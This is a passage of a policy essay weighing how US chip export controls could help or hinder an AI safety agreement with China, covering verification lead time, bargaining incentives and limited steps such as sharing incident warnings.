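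Export controls could help secure an agreement with China by giving the United States something to offer. They could also make the agreement safer to sign by lengthening the American lead. If China is seven months behind, it would have to breach the agreement secretly for some time before it took the lead, and inspectors would have that time to find the breach. A 14-month lead would give them longer, which matters while verification methods are immature.

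But controls also give China reasons to refuse a freeze. The further behind it is, the more it would give up by agreeing to stay in second place. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries, including American efforts to slow Chinese companies, has already impeded an international framework for AI safety. In an opinion article summarised in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that chip bans have failed to stop China's progress, so Washington should work with Beijing on safety instead.

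Washington can't get the full benefit of both offering to relax the chip controls and holding firm on them. If it offers to relax them, China has more reason to agree, but chip companies and allies have less reason to enforce rules that may soon disappear. If it refuses to discuss them, as Amodei seems to prefer, it needs another way to persuade China. A shared fear of losing control of AI might be enough for limited steps, such as exchanging warnings about dangerous incidents, because these don't require either country to accept the other's lead.

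Even those steps depend on openness about what went wrong. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict the release of open-weight models. But according to the podcast's summary of her argument, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests the government might "shut the door rather than share what happened".
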